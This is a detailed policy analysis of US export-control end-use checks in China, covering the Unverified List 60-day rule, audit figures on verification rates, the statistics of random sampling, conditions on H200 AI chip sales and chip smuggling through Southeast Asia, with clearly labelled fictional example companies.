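In August 2023, BIS removed another 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List shortly before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing. The trip may have influenced the timing of the announcement, but BIS normally needs a completed check before it can remove a company, and 27 checks would have taken more than a few days.

BIS also kept using the first step of the policy, although it is unclear how often. Kevin Kurland, then the senior career official in BIS's enforcement branch, told a Senate subcommittee that BIS had added 63 parties to the Unverified List "in 2023", including 31 in China that it listed because checks were not scheduled in time (Kurland 2024, *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*).

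The second figure matches the number of Chinese organizations BIS listed on October 7, 2022. BIS often reports its work by fiscal year, and fiscal year 2023 began on October 1, 2022, so Kurland may have meant those original 31 organizations. If so, his figure isn't evidence that BIS listed a second large group after the policy took effect.

Kurland also told the senators that BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. He did not mention any Chinese company that had moved because of a blocked check. As of January 2024, BIS had apparently threatened to move Chinese companies to the Entity List for this reason but had never done so.

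### The case that the rule worked

Axelrod told a Senate hearing in spring 2023 that BIS had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*. He credited the new policy. Kurland later put the first-year total at more than 130.

The best evidence for Axelrod's explanation is how soon the change came. By December 16, 2022, BIS had verified 26 Chinese parties and published their removal from the Unverified List. Officers must have made most of those visits in October and November, while China's strict pandemic controls were still in force.

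The pace of the checks is also evidence against the pandemic as the main explanation. Twenty-six successful checks in about ten weeks is roughly 11 a month. The average over the first seven months, most of which came after China had relaxed its controls, was about 13 a month. If lockdowns had been the main obstacle, the number of checks should have jumped when they ended. The figures are rough because the 26 exclude any checks that failed or did not lead to a removal, but they suggest that access had improved before China reopened.

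MOFCOM also had reasons to be less cooperative that autumn. The United States had introduced new chip controls, and in December it added 36 more companies to the Entity List, nearly all of them Chinese, including 21 that BIS described as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips. MOFCOM could have retaliated by refusing the visits, but it seems to have decided that helping the companies on the Unverified List mattered more.

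Russia's response is consistent with this. Russia faced the same deadline and did not admit the inspectors, but its companies had already lost most of their access to American goods, while Chinese companies still had substantial trade to protect. The rule may therefore work only on a government whose companies still have enough legal trade to lose.

### Other explanations

Axelrod's statements about checks in China before the policy are hard to reconcile. BIS removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List on October 7, 2022, the day it announced the policy. Axelrod said in November that BIS had completed a successful check of each one. Many had names that suggested they were in mainland cities such as Hefei, Suzhou and Wuxi. The following spring, he told the Senate that China had not scheduled "a single end-use check for us in over two years" before the policy.

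The two statements can't both be literally true. Akin Gump found that BIS had put seven of the nine on the list in February 2022, so the successful checks must have taken place between then and early October. MOFCOM had therefore begun to admit officers before the 60-day rule existed, perhaps in response to the large group of listings that February. If so, pressure on Chinese companies still worked, but BIS achieved some of the improvement with the Unverified List alone.

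BIS also requested more checks. It approved 238 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2023, up from 62 the year before, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. Some of the increase in completed checks must have come from these additional requests, because they would have led to more checks even if MOFCOM had granted requests at the same rate. However, BIS may have requested more checks because it finally expected MOFCOM to arrange them, in which case better access would partly explain the increase in requests too.

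Diplomacy could have helped too. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali in November 2022, during the second 60-day period, and both wanted to stop relations from getting worse. China could show goodwill by allowing the visits, without giving up much. Relations worsened again in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. BIS still reached more than 90 checks by that spring. Monthly figures would show whether the visits stopped during the dispute, but BIS hasn't published them.

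The end of the pandemic restrictions probably mattered more after January 2023, when officers could travel without risking quarantine. But the pace fell later in the year. If BIS completed about 90 checks in the first seven months and about 130 in all twelve, it averaged about eight a month over the last five. One likely reason is that BIS and MOFCOM had worked through the backlog of companies facing the December deadline.

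Axelrod and Kurland were defending their own policy, and there is nothing close to a controlled test because no similar country went without the rule. The timing still makes it likely that the rule sped up the visits in late 2022. The evidence that it kept them going in 2023 is weaker, because by then easier travel and BIS's additional requests were also making visits more likely.

### Is the rule fair to Chinese companies?

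BIS can start the process of putting a company on its harshest public list because of something the company did not do and could not prevent. Hutchison and Pickett (2022), two lawyers at Paul Hastings, raised this objection in *New U.S. Semiconductor Technology Controls Impose Strict Burdens, and Sow Confusion* soon after BIS announced the rule. Wilson Sonsini noted that many Chinese organizations had blamed their government's policies for missed checks. MOFCOM's 2007 order supports this explanation, since it forbids Chinese organizations to host foreign investigators without the ministry's permission.

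An Entity List entry also harms companies that had no part in the dispute, such as Minglan, which keeps its servers in Huating's hall. Larkfield would lose a customer in Suzhou because a ministry in Beijing had not answered a letter.

BIS replies that the listing reflects a risk and does not accuse the company of anything. It considers a server it can't inspect equally worrying whether the company or the ministry keeps the officer out. The Entity List requirement lets American officials review each sale before more goods go to a buyer they can't check. Axelrod also stressed that the Unverified List is "not an automatic pipeline" to the Entity List, and that companies come off the Unverified List when a check succeeds.

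This is a good defense of the first step, since the Unverified List's restrictions are fairly mild, but it is weaker for the Entity List. BIS applied a policy of denial to the Russian companies' applications, so they did not get a neutral review of each sale. Removal also takes a unanimous vote, so a company might stay on the list even if MOFCOM finally allowed a visit.

Another argument for the rule is that MOFCOM could delay checks without consequence if nothing happened to the companies. BIS could instead restrict exports to the whole country until checks resumed, but that would hurt many more honest buyers.

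The deadlines may also make a missed check more informative. Before the rule, MOFCOM left nearly all companies waiting, so a delay revealed little about any one of them. Now MOFCOM can protect a company by scheduling a visit, so if it doesn't, it may not want the Americans to see the site. This inference is safer for a large state-owned chip maker than for a small trader, which may stay on the list because nobody at the company has the connections to get its request to the right official.

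### Does the threat still work?

The memorandum still seems to be official Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) policy. It is listed on the bureau's *Enforcement Policy Memos* page, although the page is undated, and BIS does not appear to have publicly withdrawn it. BIS would have to publish a new rule to repeal the amendment to the EAR, but it could stop following the memorandum without announcing it.

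By January 2024, officials had already begun to describe the policy less firmly. Axelrod had said BIS "will" start each listing process, but Kurland told the Senate that BIS "may" list the company. BIS's annual guidelines also let its analysts decide whether to nominate a company for the Unverified List.

BIS then stopped updating both lists. The Unverified List did not change between late April 2025 and mid-July 2026. On July 29, 2026, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS that it had made no additions to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. It had made 463 in 2022 and 465 in 2023.

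Warren's letter is slightly inconsistent, because she later asks why there have "only been four additions" in 2026. She probably meant the four notices BIS had published in the Federal Register that year, which she mentions earlier. Koren and Spicher's analysis supports her main claim.

The trade truce with China is the most likely reason for the long pause, but additions were already falling before most of the pause. In January 2026, the lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, already described a sharp decline. BIS may also have had fewer staff. Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff and license applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023.

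Pausing the Unverified List stops the 60-day rule from working, even if the memorandum remains in force. If BIS had asked to visit Huating on March 1, 2026, the first period would have ended on April 30. Without a listing on May 15, the second period would not have begun. Even if BIS had listed Huating and later won the committee's vote, the administration might still have held back the Entity List entry, as it reportedly did with DeepSeek.

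The empty record may also mean that MOFCOM was scheduling every visit within 60 days, which would have given BIS no reason under the rule to list anyone. This more favorable explanation fits what Peters told Congress in February 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule is working perfectly or BIS has stopped using it. BIS could settle the question by publishing how many requests had passed the 60-day mark and what it did about each of them.

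BIS can also put pressure on China without using the lists. It can refuse or delay a license for H200 chips until an officer has visited the buyer. It can also notify an individual American seller that sales to a particular customer need a license. BIS expanded this power in September 2022 and can use it without waiting for the interagency committee. Such a notice binds only the sellers that receive it, so the customer could look for another supplier.

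Withholding licenses is the stronger of these measures for AI chips, because every seller needs a license. It would also block the American chipmakers' sales that the administration decided in January 2026 to consider. MOFCOM therefore has to judge whether Washington would give up those sales over a missed inspection.

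## How many checks are done in China, and what do the completion rates measure?

BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications in mainland China and Hong Kong in the five fiscal years to September 2024, an average of about 128 a year. When auditors examined its records, BIS had closed about 85 percent of them and had never carried out at least 3.6 percent. These rates measure how well BIS keeps up with its caseload. BIS has not published what its officers found, so the rates cannot be used to work out how many Chinese buyers used American goods as promised.

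### The yearly counts

The figures come from the June 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The auditors used IMS-R, BIS's database of checks, to identify every post-shipment verification that BIS had approved for goods exported to the mainland or Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. They compared these with the total number of exports, using unpublished data from the government's system for reporting imports and exports.

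| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The auditors wrote that BIS checks less than 1 percent of these exports each year. Over the five years, the share was about 0.007 percent. The number of approvals nearly quadrupled in fiscal year 2023, when the 60-day rule began, and then fell by more than a quarter.

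The audit leaves out pre-license checks, but this probably makes little difference because BIS does so few of them. The audit also does not separate the mainland from Hong Kong, which matters more because BIS needs MOFCOM's cooperation only on the mainland. A year with many checks in Hong Kong could therefore look like a year of good access to China.

China and Hong Kong account for roughly a tenth of BIS's end-use checks. The inspector general's May 2026 audit counted 2,988 checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and the 300 verifications approved for China and Hong Kong in those years equal about 10 percent of that total. The 174 approvals in 2024 equal about 12 percent of the more than 1,440 checks that BIS completed in 60 countries that year, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). Both shares are rough because the worldwide totals include pre-license checks, and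 the 2024 total covers completed checks rather than approvals.

There seems to be no public count of end-use checks in China after September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Congress a worldwide total for fiscal year 2025, but no figure for China and no ratings. The published numbers for China therefore end more than a year before BIS began considering H200 sales to China case by case.

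### The 99 open cases

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in IMS-R. BIS had never carried out 23 of them. The public version of the audit hides what the goods were but shows their value by category. The goods were worth about $76,000 per verification on average. The lowest-value category had one verification, for goods worth $3,150, and the highest-value category had two, for goods worth $664,000 in total.

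The other 76 were open mainly because of unfinished paperwork. Officers had made most of the visits, but the specialists in Washington had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. Two of these cases had been open for more than four years.

The auditors wrote that "most" of the 76 verifications had taken place, which implies that some had not. The 23 is therefore a minimum.

BIS objected to the auditors' overall conclusion but did not dispute their counts. Its only technical correction was that BIS "conducts" law enforcement actions and does not merely support them.

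The inspector general's June audit covers only how BIS monitored its verifications. A second part of the project concerns how BIS selects and completes verifications of goods restricted for China, and the auditors said they would report separately if they found problems there.

### What the rates measure

The same data produce several different rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
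| Closure rate | 543 of 642 | 84.6% |
| Known not to have been carried out | 23 of 642 | 3.6% |
| Completion rate, if BIS carried out all 76 late cases | 619 of 642 | 96.4% |
| Completion rate, if BIS carried out just over half of the 76 | 582 of 642 | 90.7% |

The closure rate is lower than the completion rate because it counts a finished visit with late paperwork as a failure. It therefore does not show that China blocked 15 percent of the checks.

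Both completion rates count each of the 543 closed cases as a visit by an officer. But BIS can close a case as unverified if the company can't be found or the officer can't get in, so in some of those cases an officer may never have seen the goods. The real completion rate could be lower than 90 percent, depending on how many such cases there were.

The check on Huating, the fictional data-center operator in Suzhou, could end in three ways. The officer might find all 50 servers and rate the check favorable. The officer might find only 30, hear that Huating sold the rest, and rate it unfavorable. Or MOFCOM might never offer a date, and BIS might eventually close the case as unverified. Each outcome would add one closed case to BIS's records and raise the closure rate equally.

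An outsider would need the ratings to learn how many buyers had complied. The public report defines the three ratings but does not give the number of checks that received each one.

Specialists failed to put the Chinese parties on the watch list in 13 of the 76 late cases, so at least those 13, or about 17 percent, had unfavorable or unverified results. Five of the 13 also lacked an investigative lead and were probably unfavorable, since BIS requires a lead only for that rating. The number could be higher, because the auditors counted only cases in which BIS had failed to follow up. The 17 percent can't be applied to all 642 verifications, because difficult cases may take longer to write up, which would make bad results more common among the late ones.

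### How the approvals fit with a two-year stoppage

BIS approved 168 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 and 2021. Yet BIS says China allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022. Kurland repeated this claim in January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

The two sets of facts can be reconciled because a supervisor in Washington approves the checks without needing anything from MOFCOM. BIS could therefore approve dozens of mainland checks in a year when none took place. In addition, some of the approvals were for Hong Kong, though the audit doesn't show how many.

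If the stoppage began in the summer or autumn of 2020, BIS would have approved most of the 84 verifications from fiscal year 2020 before it began. That leaves mainly the 84 approvals from fiscal year 2021 and the 62 from 2022 to explain, a total of 146.

It is unclear what happened to the mainland cases among the 146. If MOFCOM blocked them all and they stayed open, they should be among the verifications that BIS never carried out. The auditors found only 23 such verifications over all five years, plus an unknown minority of the 76 late cases.

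Some of the blocked checks probably went ahead once MOFCOM began scheduling visits again. BIS may have closed others as unverified. In February 2022, for instance, it put 33 Chinese and Hong Kong parties on the Unverified List, which it can do only if it was unable to complete a check satisfactorily. If BIS closed those cases at the time, they would count toward the 85 percent.

The claim that checks stopped completely may also be slightly exaggerated, since BIS seems to have verified a few mainland companies in 2022 before it announced the 60-day rule. But the audit does not disprove the claim, because the closure rate could be high even if there was a period when no officer entered a mainland company.

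The figures for the following year are easier to reconcile. The 238 approvals in fiscal year 2023 are enough to cover the more than 130 checks that BIS said it completed in China in the policy's first year. The remaining approved checks were either in Hong Kong or not yet completed.

### The dispute over the denominator

Only one check is done for every 14,600 exports. BIS argues that this kind of comparison is unfair because it includes huge numbers of shipments that no export control officer would want to inspect.

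The May 2026 audit, which was about Russia and Belarus, compared checks with all American exports. BIS replied that the "vast majority" of exports are not under its jurisdiction, and that many others, such as agricultural goods, are not risky enough to justify a national security check. The same objection applies to the China figures, though BIS did not repeat it in its reply to the June audit.

The point about risk is stronger than the point about jurisdiction, because the EAR cover even ordinary EAR99 goods. BIS would have done better to write that most exports are of no security interest. Soybeans shipped to Shanghai, for example, increase the denominator but don't make the inspections less adequate.

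The inspector general replied that BIS still needs a reliable way to find dangerous exports, even if other exports are harmless. BIS had refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. It said the right number depends on the administration's changing priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that an "arbitrary" target would encourage staff to rush their visits.

BIS is right that a quota can do harm. An officer who needs 20 more visits by September may choose 20 easy ones. But BIS already sets yearly targets for checks in its performance plan, as the auditors pointed out, so its staff face that pressure anyway. An assessment also doesn't have to produce a quota. BIS could estimate how many checks it needs and then explain why it can't do them all.

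The access argument is weak for a similar reason. If MOFCOM permits only 50 visits when BIS needs 200, it is useful to know the size of the shortfall. Kessler's request for 40 more enforcement officials overseas would also be easier to judge if BIS had worked out how many checks those officials need to make.

### A better denominator

The number of checks can also be compared with the number of license applications instead of exports. BIS reviewed 4,553 applications for exports and reexports to China in fiscal year 2022, worth $204.8 billion, according to figures quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. BIS approved 62 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong that year. That is one verification for every 73 applications, compared with one for every 32,600 exports.

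Licensing volume was not unusually low that year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) counted 24,048 license applications for China in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, or about 4,800 a year.

But applications are an imperfect basis for comparison too. BIS rejects some and returns others without a decision, so nothing ships under them. An approved license can cover many shipments over four years. BIS also checks goods that needed no license, so some of the 62 verifications may have been unrelated to any application. The ratio of one to 73 is closer to what BIS has in mind, but it is not a true inspection rate.

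A better denominator would be the number of shipments of *controlled* goods, broken down by type. The inspection rate for all licensed goods could be high even if the rate for the most dangerous ones were low. CSET similarly notes that BIS's published licensing totals do not show what share of the goods are highly sensitive.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Data by Export Control Classification Number* already lists the value of exports by control code, destination and type of license. BIS could add the value of the goods its officers saw under each code. The table would then show, for example, the share by value of licensed AI servers sent to China in a given year that officers had seen.

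For AI chips, it would also help to count sites, because officers visit buildings and one data center may hold thousands of chips from dozens of shipments. If 40 data centers in China held all the licensed chips and BIS visited 20, it would have covered half the sites. Those 20 sites could hold 90 percent of the chips if BIS chose the largest data centers, or 10 percent if it chose the smallest. BIS would need to publish the shares of both sites and chips covered to avoid being misleading.

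The right denominator, trade that is subject to licensing, is also growing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) wrote that its policies had subjected a growing volume of trade with China to licensing over the previous six years. Worldwide, the value or volume of exports that need a BIS license rose by about 126 percent between 2014 and 2024, according to information BIS gave the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. BIS can fairly exclude goods such as soybeans, but each new control leaves fewer shipments that it can exclude as harmless.

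None of these denominators includes chips that smugglers send to China through another country. The export records for those chips show Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, so BIS could inspect every licensed shipment to China and still miss them.

### What a random sample could prove

Checks can be informative even when the inspection rate is low. Pollsters can describe a country of 300 million people from a thousand interviews if they pick the people at random. BIS could pick its checks in a similar way.

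Suppose BIS had chosen its 174 verifications in fiscal year 2024 at random from all exports to China and Hong Kong, carried out every one, and found no violations. (This is an invented result, since the real ones are not public.) If a share *p* of all exports involved a violation, the chance that one randomly chosen export was clean would be 1 − *p*. The chance that all 174 were clean would be

(1 − *p*)^174.

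This chance equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.017. If 1.7 percent or more of the exports involved a violation, BIS would have had at most a 5 percent chance of finding none. It could therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate was below about 1.7 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of checks is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

At a violation rate of 1.7 percent, about 30,000 of that year's 1.79 million exports would be violations. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1 percent, BIS would need to find no violations in about 3,000 random checks, more than the 1,840 it made worldwide in fiscal year 2025.

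The number of exports hardly affects this calculation. If the 174 checks were chosen at random, they would give almost the same limit for 100,000 exports as for 10 million. The number matters much more for deterrence, because a dishonest buyer with a one in 10,000 chance of a visit has little reason to worry.

### Why BIS's checks are not a random sample

BIS chooses checks where something looks suspicious. Kurland (2024) told the Senate that the overwhelming majority of a recent year's checks were aimed at Russian and Iranian evasion or at exports that might reach Chinese military or surveillance programs. This is a sensible use of a few officers, but the results are hard to generalize.

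In a hypothetical set of 100,000 shipments, 1,000 look risky, and 20 percent of those, or 200, involve a violation. Only 1 percent of the other 99,000 do, but that is 990 shipments. If BIS checks only the risky shipments, it will find violations in about 20 percent of its checks, although the true rate for all shipments is about 1.2 percent. More than four-fifths of the violations will be among the shipments it doesn't check.

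Favorable results would be just as hard to interpret. If BIS's specialists are good at spotting risky buyers, 174 clean visits to the most suspicious ones would suggest that the others are even less likely to break the rules. But if serious smugglers know how to look ordinary, those visits would reveal almost nothing about them. The inspector general found that specialists chose checks in different ways and didn't record their reasons, so outsiders can't tell which possibility is closer to the truth.

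Advance notice causes a separate problem. The calculation assumes that an officer who visits a violator will always discover the violation. On the mainland, arranging the visit through MOFCOM may give the company time to prepare. If only some violators would be caught, the limit has to be divided by the share who would:

| Share of violators that a visit would expose | Highest violation rate consistent with 174 clean random checks |
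|---|---|
| All | 1.7% |
| Half | 3.4% |
| One in ten | 17% |
| None | No limit |

Nobody has published an estimate of this share for China, and it probably varies. A company that has sold its servers and kept no record of them would struggle to pass a check even with a month's notice, while one that needs to correct a few documents might do it in an afternoon.

The 180-day limit on mainland checks has a similar effect, because a favorable rating can't rule out a resale that happens on day 200.

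Even a small number of missed visits can matter. The 23 verifications that BIS never carried out are 3.6 percent of the 642 total, about twice the 1.7 percent limit in the example. If each of the 23 involved a violation, the rate among the 642 would be at least 3.6 percent, even if every completed visit was clean. This worst case is unlikely, because the auditors blamed the missed checks on poor oversight at BIS. But if MOFCOM can decide which visits never happen, the missed ones may be the most important.

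BIS could fix part of this by choosing a small share of its checks at random from licensed shipments. Sixty such checks a year without a violation would suggest a violation rate below about 5 percent among those shipments, if the visits were good enough to expose violations. BIS would have to give up some visits to more suspicious buyers, which may be why it doesn't appear to check at random.

### How other checks compare

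Without ratings for China, the nearest comparisons are BIS's checks elsewhere and a similar program at the State Department.

About 20 percent of BIS's Russia-related checks were not favorable, including the roughly 6 percent that showed signs of a violation. BIS told the Senate subcommittee's staff that the average for all checks was about a quarter. The lower Russia-related rate is a little surprising, since those checks were supposed to target risky buyers, but the two figures may cover different periods.

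They may also rest on different definitions. The inspector general's count of 676 Russia-related checks is about half the 1,304 that BIS reported to the subcommittee for the same two years, because it includes only checks that IMS-R identified as *primarily* about Russia or Belarus. The choice of definition may change the percentage too.

The State Department's Blue Lantern program monitors exports of weapons and other defense goods. It dates from 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Obtains Data on Arms Export End-use Monitoring*. Like BIS, the State Department targets its checks. It compares the parties in license applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names and uses matches to flag cases for a possible check.

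| Fiscal year | Blue Lantern cases closed | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not given here | more than 40% |
| 2022 | 226 | 30% |
| 2024 | 341 | more than a third |
| 2025 | more than 350 | 27% |

The figures for 2022 come from the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, and those for the other years from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Blue Lantern uses "unfavorable" more broadly than BIS does, so its much higher percentages are not directly comparable with BIS's 6 percent for the Russia-related checks. In the 2019 results, the term covered cases in which officials could not verify the information on an application. In fiscal year 2025, the most common cause of an unfavorable result was a refusal to cooperate (55 cases), and in nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign company existed. BIS would normally rate both kinds of case "unverified." The fair comparison is therefore between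 Blue Lantern's 27 percent and the 20 to 25 percent of BIS checks that were either unfavorable or unverified, and the difference is not large.

Small samples can make Blue Lantern's regional figures misleading. The unfavorable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. But the region accounted for only 4 percent of the roughly 390 checks that the State Department started in 2025, or about 16, so a handful of cases could have caused most of the change.

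Blue Lantern's rate of 23 percent for East Asia and the Pacific is a poor estimate for China. The United States has an arms embargo on China, so few if any of those cases can have involved legal sales of defense goods to mainland companies. The buyers, the goods and the host governments' cooperation are all different.

The program is more useful as an example of what a government can publish, because the State Department reports its results by region and by cause every year without naming the companies. The Commerce Department has argued in the past that publishing even the number of checks in China would help people evade the rules. The inspector general has since published yearly counts, and adding a table of ratings for the mainland and Hong Kong would probably not help evaders much more.

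### The 2025 reporting law

The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which President Trump signed in August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to report every year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. Each report must include the date, location and result of end-use checks. The first was due in August 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

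The law covers only a small part of the problem. It applies to checks and license applications involving parties that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and are on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, another BIS list of restricted companies. It does not cover companies that are on the Unverified List but neither of those lists, or ordinary buyers such as Huating, whose servers are the kind of goods that BIS might actually license.

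There may be little to report about the covered companies. BIS wrote in its annual report that it granted only 16 new licenses to Entity List companies worldwide in the last three quarters of 2025. The law could still produce useful information about older licenses and about goods that didn't need a license.

The public will see even less, because the law exempts information about individual checks from disclosure and allows only total figures on license applications to be made public. BIS must also leave out anything that could jeopardize an investigation. As of early December 2026, no figures on checks in China appear to have been published under the law.

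Before the new law, the leaders of the relevant committees could request the results, as Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains. The law now requires the department to send the information without being asked, if it has the money to prepare the report. A committee can also release confidential details if its full membership decides that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest".

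## Can a visit show who is using an AI chip?

An officer's visit can show fairly well whether the AI chips a company is supposed to have are there that day. It is weaker evidence of whether the chips will stay there or who really controls the site, and it shows very little about who uses the chips over a network. Checks in China miss chips smuggled into the country, because the export records don't name anyone there for an officer to visit.

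### What an officer can learn in a server hall

Suppose an officer visits Huating, the fictional operator in Suzhou that received 50 servers from Larkfield and secretly sold 20. With a list of serial numbers, the officer doesn't need to inspect every machine. If the officer picks five servers from the list at random and asks to see them, the chance that all five are still there is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46),

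or about 7 percent. Five requests would therefore expose the sale about 93 percent of the time, as long as the officer chooses the servers and not Huating.

A serial number on the case identifies the server but not the chips inside it. Someone could remove the H200s and leave the case in the rack. To rule this out, the officer would have to open some servers or ask Huating to run a program that reads the chips' own serial numbers. Huating could falsify the program's output because it would run on Huating's computer, so an officer without technical training might want to bring an engineer.

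Even a perfect count is accurate only for the day of the visit, because Huating could sell 20 servers the next morning. The officer can look for signs that the company plans to keep the servers, such as a long lease, a power contract or expensive cooling equipment, but these show only that moving them would be costly. A second visit would be better evidence, if BIS could arrange one within the 180-day limit on mainland checks.

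To find out who controls the site, the officer can ask who signed the lease, who pays the staff and who holds the keys. But a company on the Entity List might own the operator through several layers of shareholders, and the officer would see no sign of this in the hall. Analysts can often learn more about ownership from Chinese corporate records than an officer can on site.

Remote use is the hardest thing to check. A server that trains a model for a customer in another city looks the same as one that recommends shoes for Minglan, the fictional online shop. The power meter shows how hard the machines are working but not who is using them. The officer could ask for contracts, invoices and access logs, which record the accounts that connected to the servers. Unlike a physical count, these records cover the days between visits. But Huating keeps the logs and could edit them, and an account in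 one company's name may belong to a reseller that passes the access on to others.

Even an honest operator might have to withhold its logs, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without government approval.

### The conditions on H200 sales

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales relies mainly on promises to control remote use. If Huating rents out computing power, Larkfield must verify that Huating will not transfer "model weights" trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS authorizes it. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere. Huating also must not give barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

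An officer has almost no way to check these promises on site, because weights are computer files that someone can copy without moving a server. The promises could still be useful if an employee later reported a violation, because BIS would have a written statement to compare with the facts.

BIS seems to require access to the buyers. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that Chinese companies had to accept inspections to buy H200s, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. He did not say whether any inspections had taken place.

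The condition goes further than the published rule. But the pre-approved buyers of 2007 made a similar promise and then needed MOFCOM's permission to keep it, and a buyer of H200s probably needs that permission too.

BIS could do more before it grants the licenses. It estimated that the January rule would bring in about 100 more applications a year. Officers average 147 visits a year each, so those in the two Beijing positions could probably do a pre-license check for each of those applications if MOFCOM agreed. Some applications would require visits to several companies, but the workload would still be manageable.

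### How many H200s have gone to China?

BIS has released only vague figures. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He gave Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that his description covered the mainland and Hong Kong.

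By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If this and the earlier account are both right, nearly all of these chips arrived within about four months. They were stuck there because the Chinese government did not want to depend more on American technology and was withholding approval for large-scale imports.

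ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips to the mainland in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licenses are thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of these have to stay outside the mainland.

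BIS can inspect the stockpile in Hong Kong without going through MOFCOM. An officer counting boxes in a warehouse there also doesn't have to worry about remote users, because nobody can use a chip that isn't plugged in. It is harder to tell who is using the chips once they move to data centers on the mainland.

The 180-day limit on inspections runs from shipment. If that means shipment from the United States, chips that wait six months in Hong Kong could reach a data center in Suzhou after BIS's time to inspect them there has run out. It is unclear how the 2004 understanding treats goods that stop in Hong Kong on the way.

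The stockpile also weakens BIS's main threat, which is to refuse further licenses if MOFCOM blocks a visit. A refusal would put little pressure on a government that is already keeping the chips out. It would hurt the Chinese technology companies that want the chips, and also the US government, which is due 25 percent of the sales revenue under the administration's deal with Nvidia.

### Approved companies with empty offices

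A visit is most useful for the simpler task of checking whether the buyer has a real business at its stated address. In November 2026, The New York Times reported that BIS had approved a 17-month-old company called New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers. Its listed address in a Beijing industrial park was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report by Times of AI. The park's management had no record of the company.

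The newspaper had already found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra. By then, about two dozen Chinese companies, including Baidu and BYD, had permission to buy or handle H200s.

A company with an empty office isn't necessarily a front, since it may have registered at one address and put its workshop at another. But an officer making a pre-license check would have asked to see the workshop before BIS granted the license. A reporter discovered the problem without any right of entry, so BIS could learn something even from an officer who only looked at the building from the street and spoke to the management, if China allowed that.

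The newspaper also found corporate records that connect two of New Matrix's main owners to companies linked to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road, though the US government has not made such a finding. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper. A visit to the office would not have revealed the connection, so BIS needs to check corporate records as well as premises.

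BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. It is unclear whether an officer visited either company. Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. That may have left staff little time to arrange visits.

### Why smuggled chips escape the checks in China

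BIS starts a check from a license application or an export record, and the officer visits the company named there. Suppose Larkfield sells servers to a company in Malaysia, which secretly resells them to a buyer in Shenzhen. The American records still show the servers in Malaysia. BIS doesn't know the buyer exists, so it has no reason to ask MOFCOM for a visit. Even if an informant revealed the buyer's address, there would be no End-User Statement from the buyer on which to base a visit.

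C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

This trade may be large. The March 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case alleges a conspiracy to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

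If the allegations are true, the best place to catch the scheme with an end-use check was Southeast Asia, where the declared buyers were. An officer there could have asked to see the servers. If the companies had already sent them on, they would have had to explain where the servers were.

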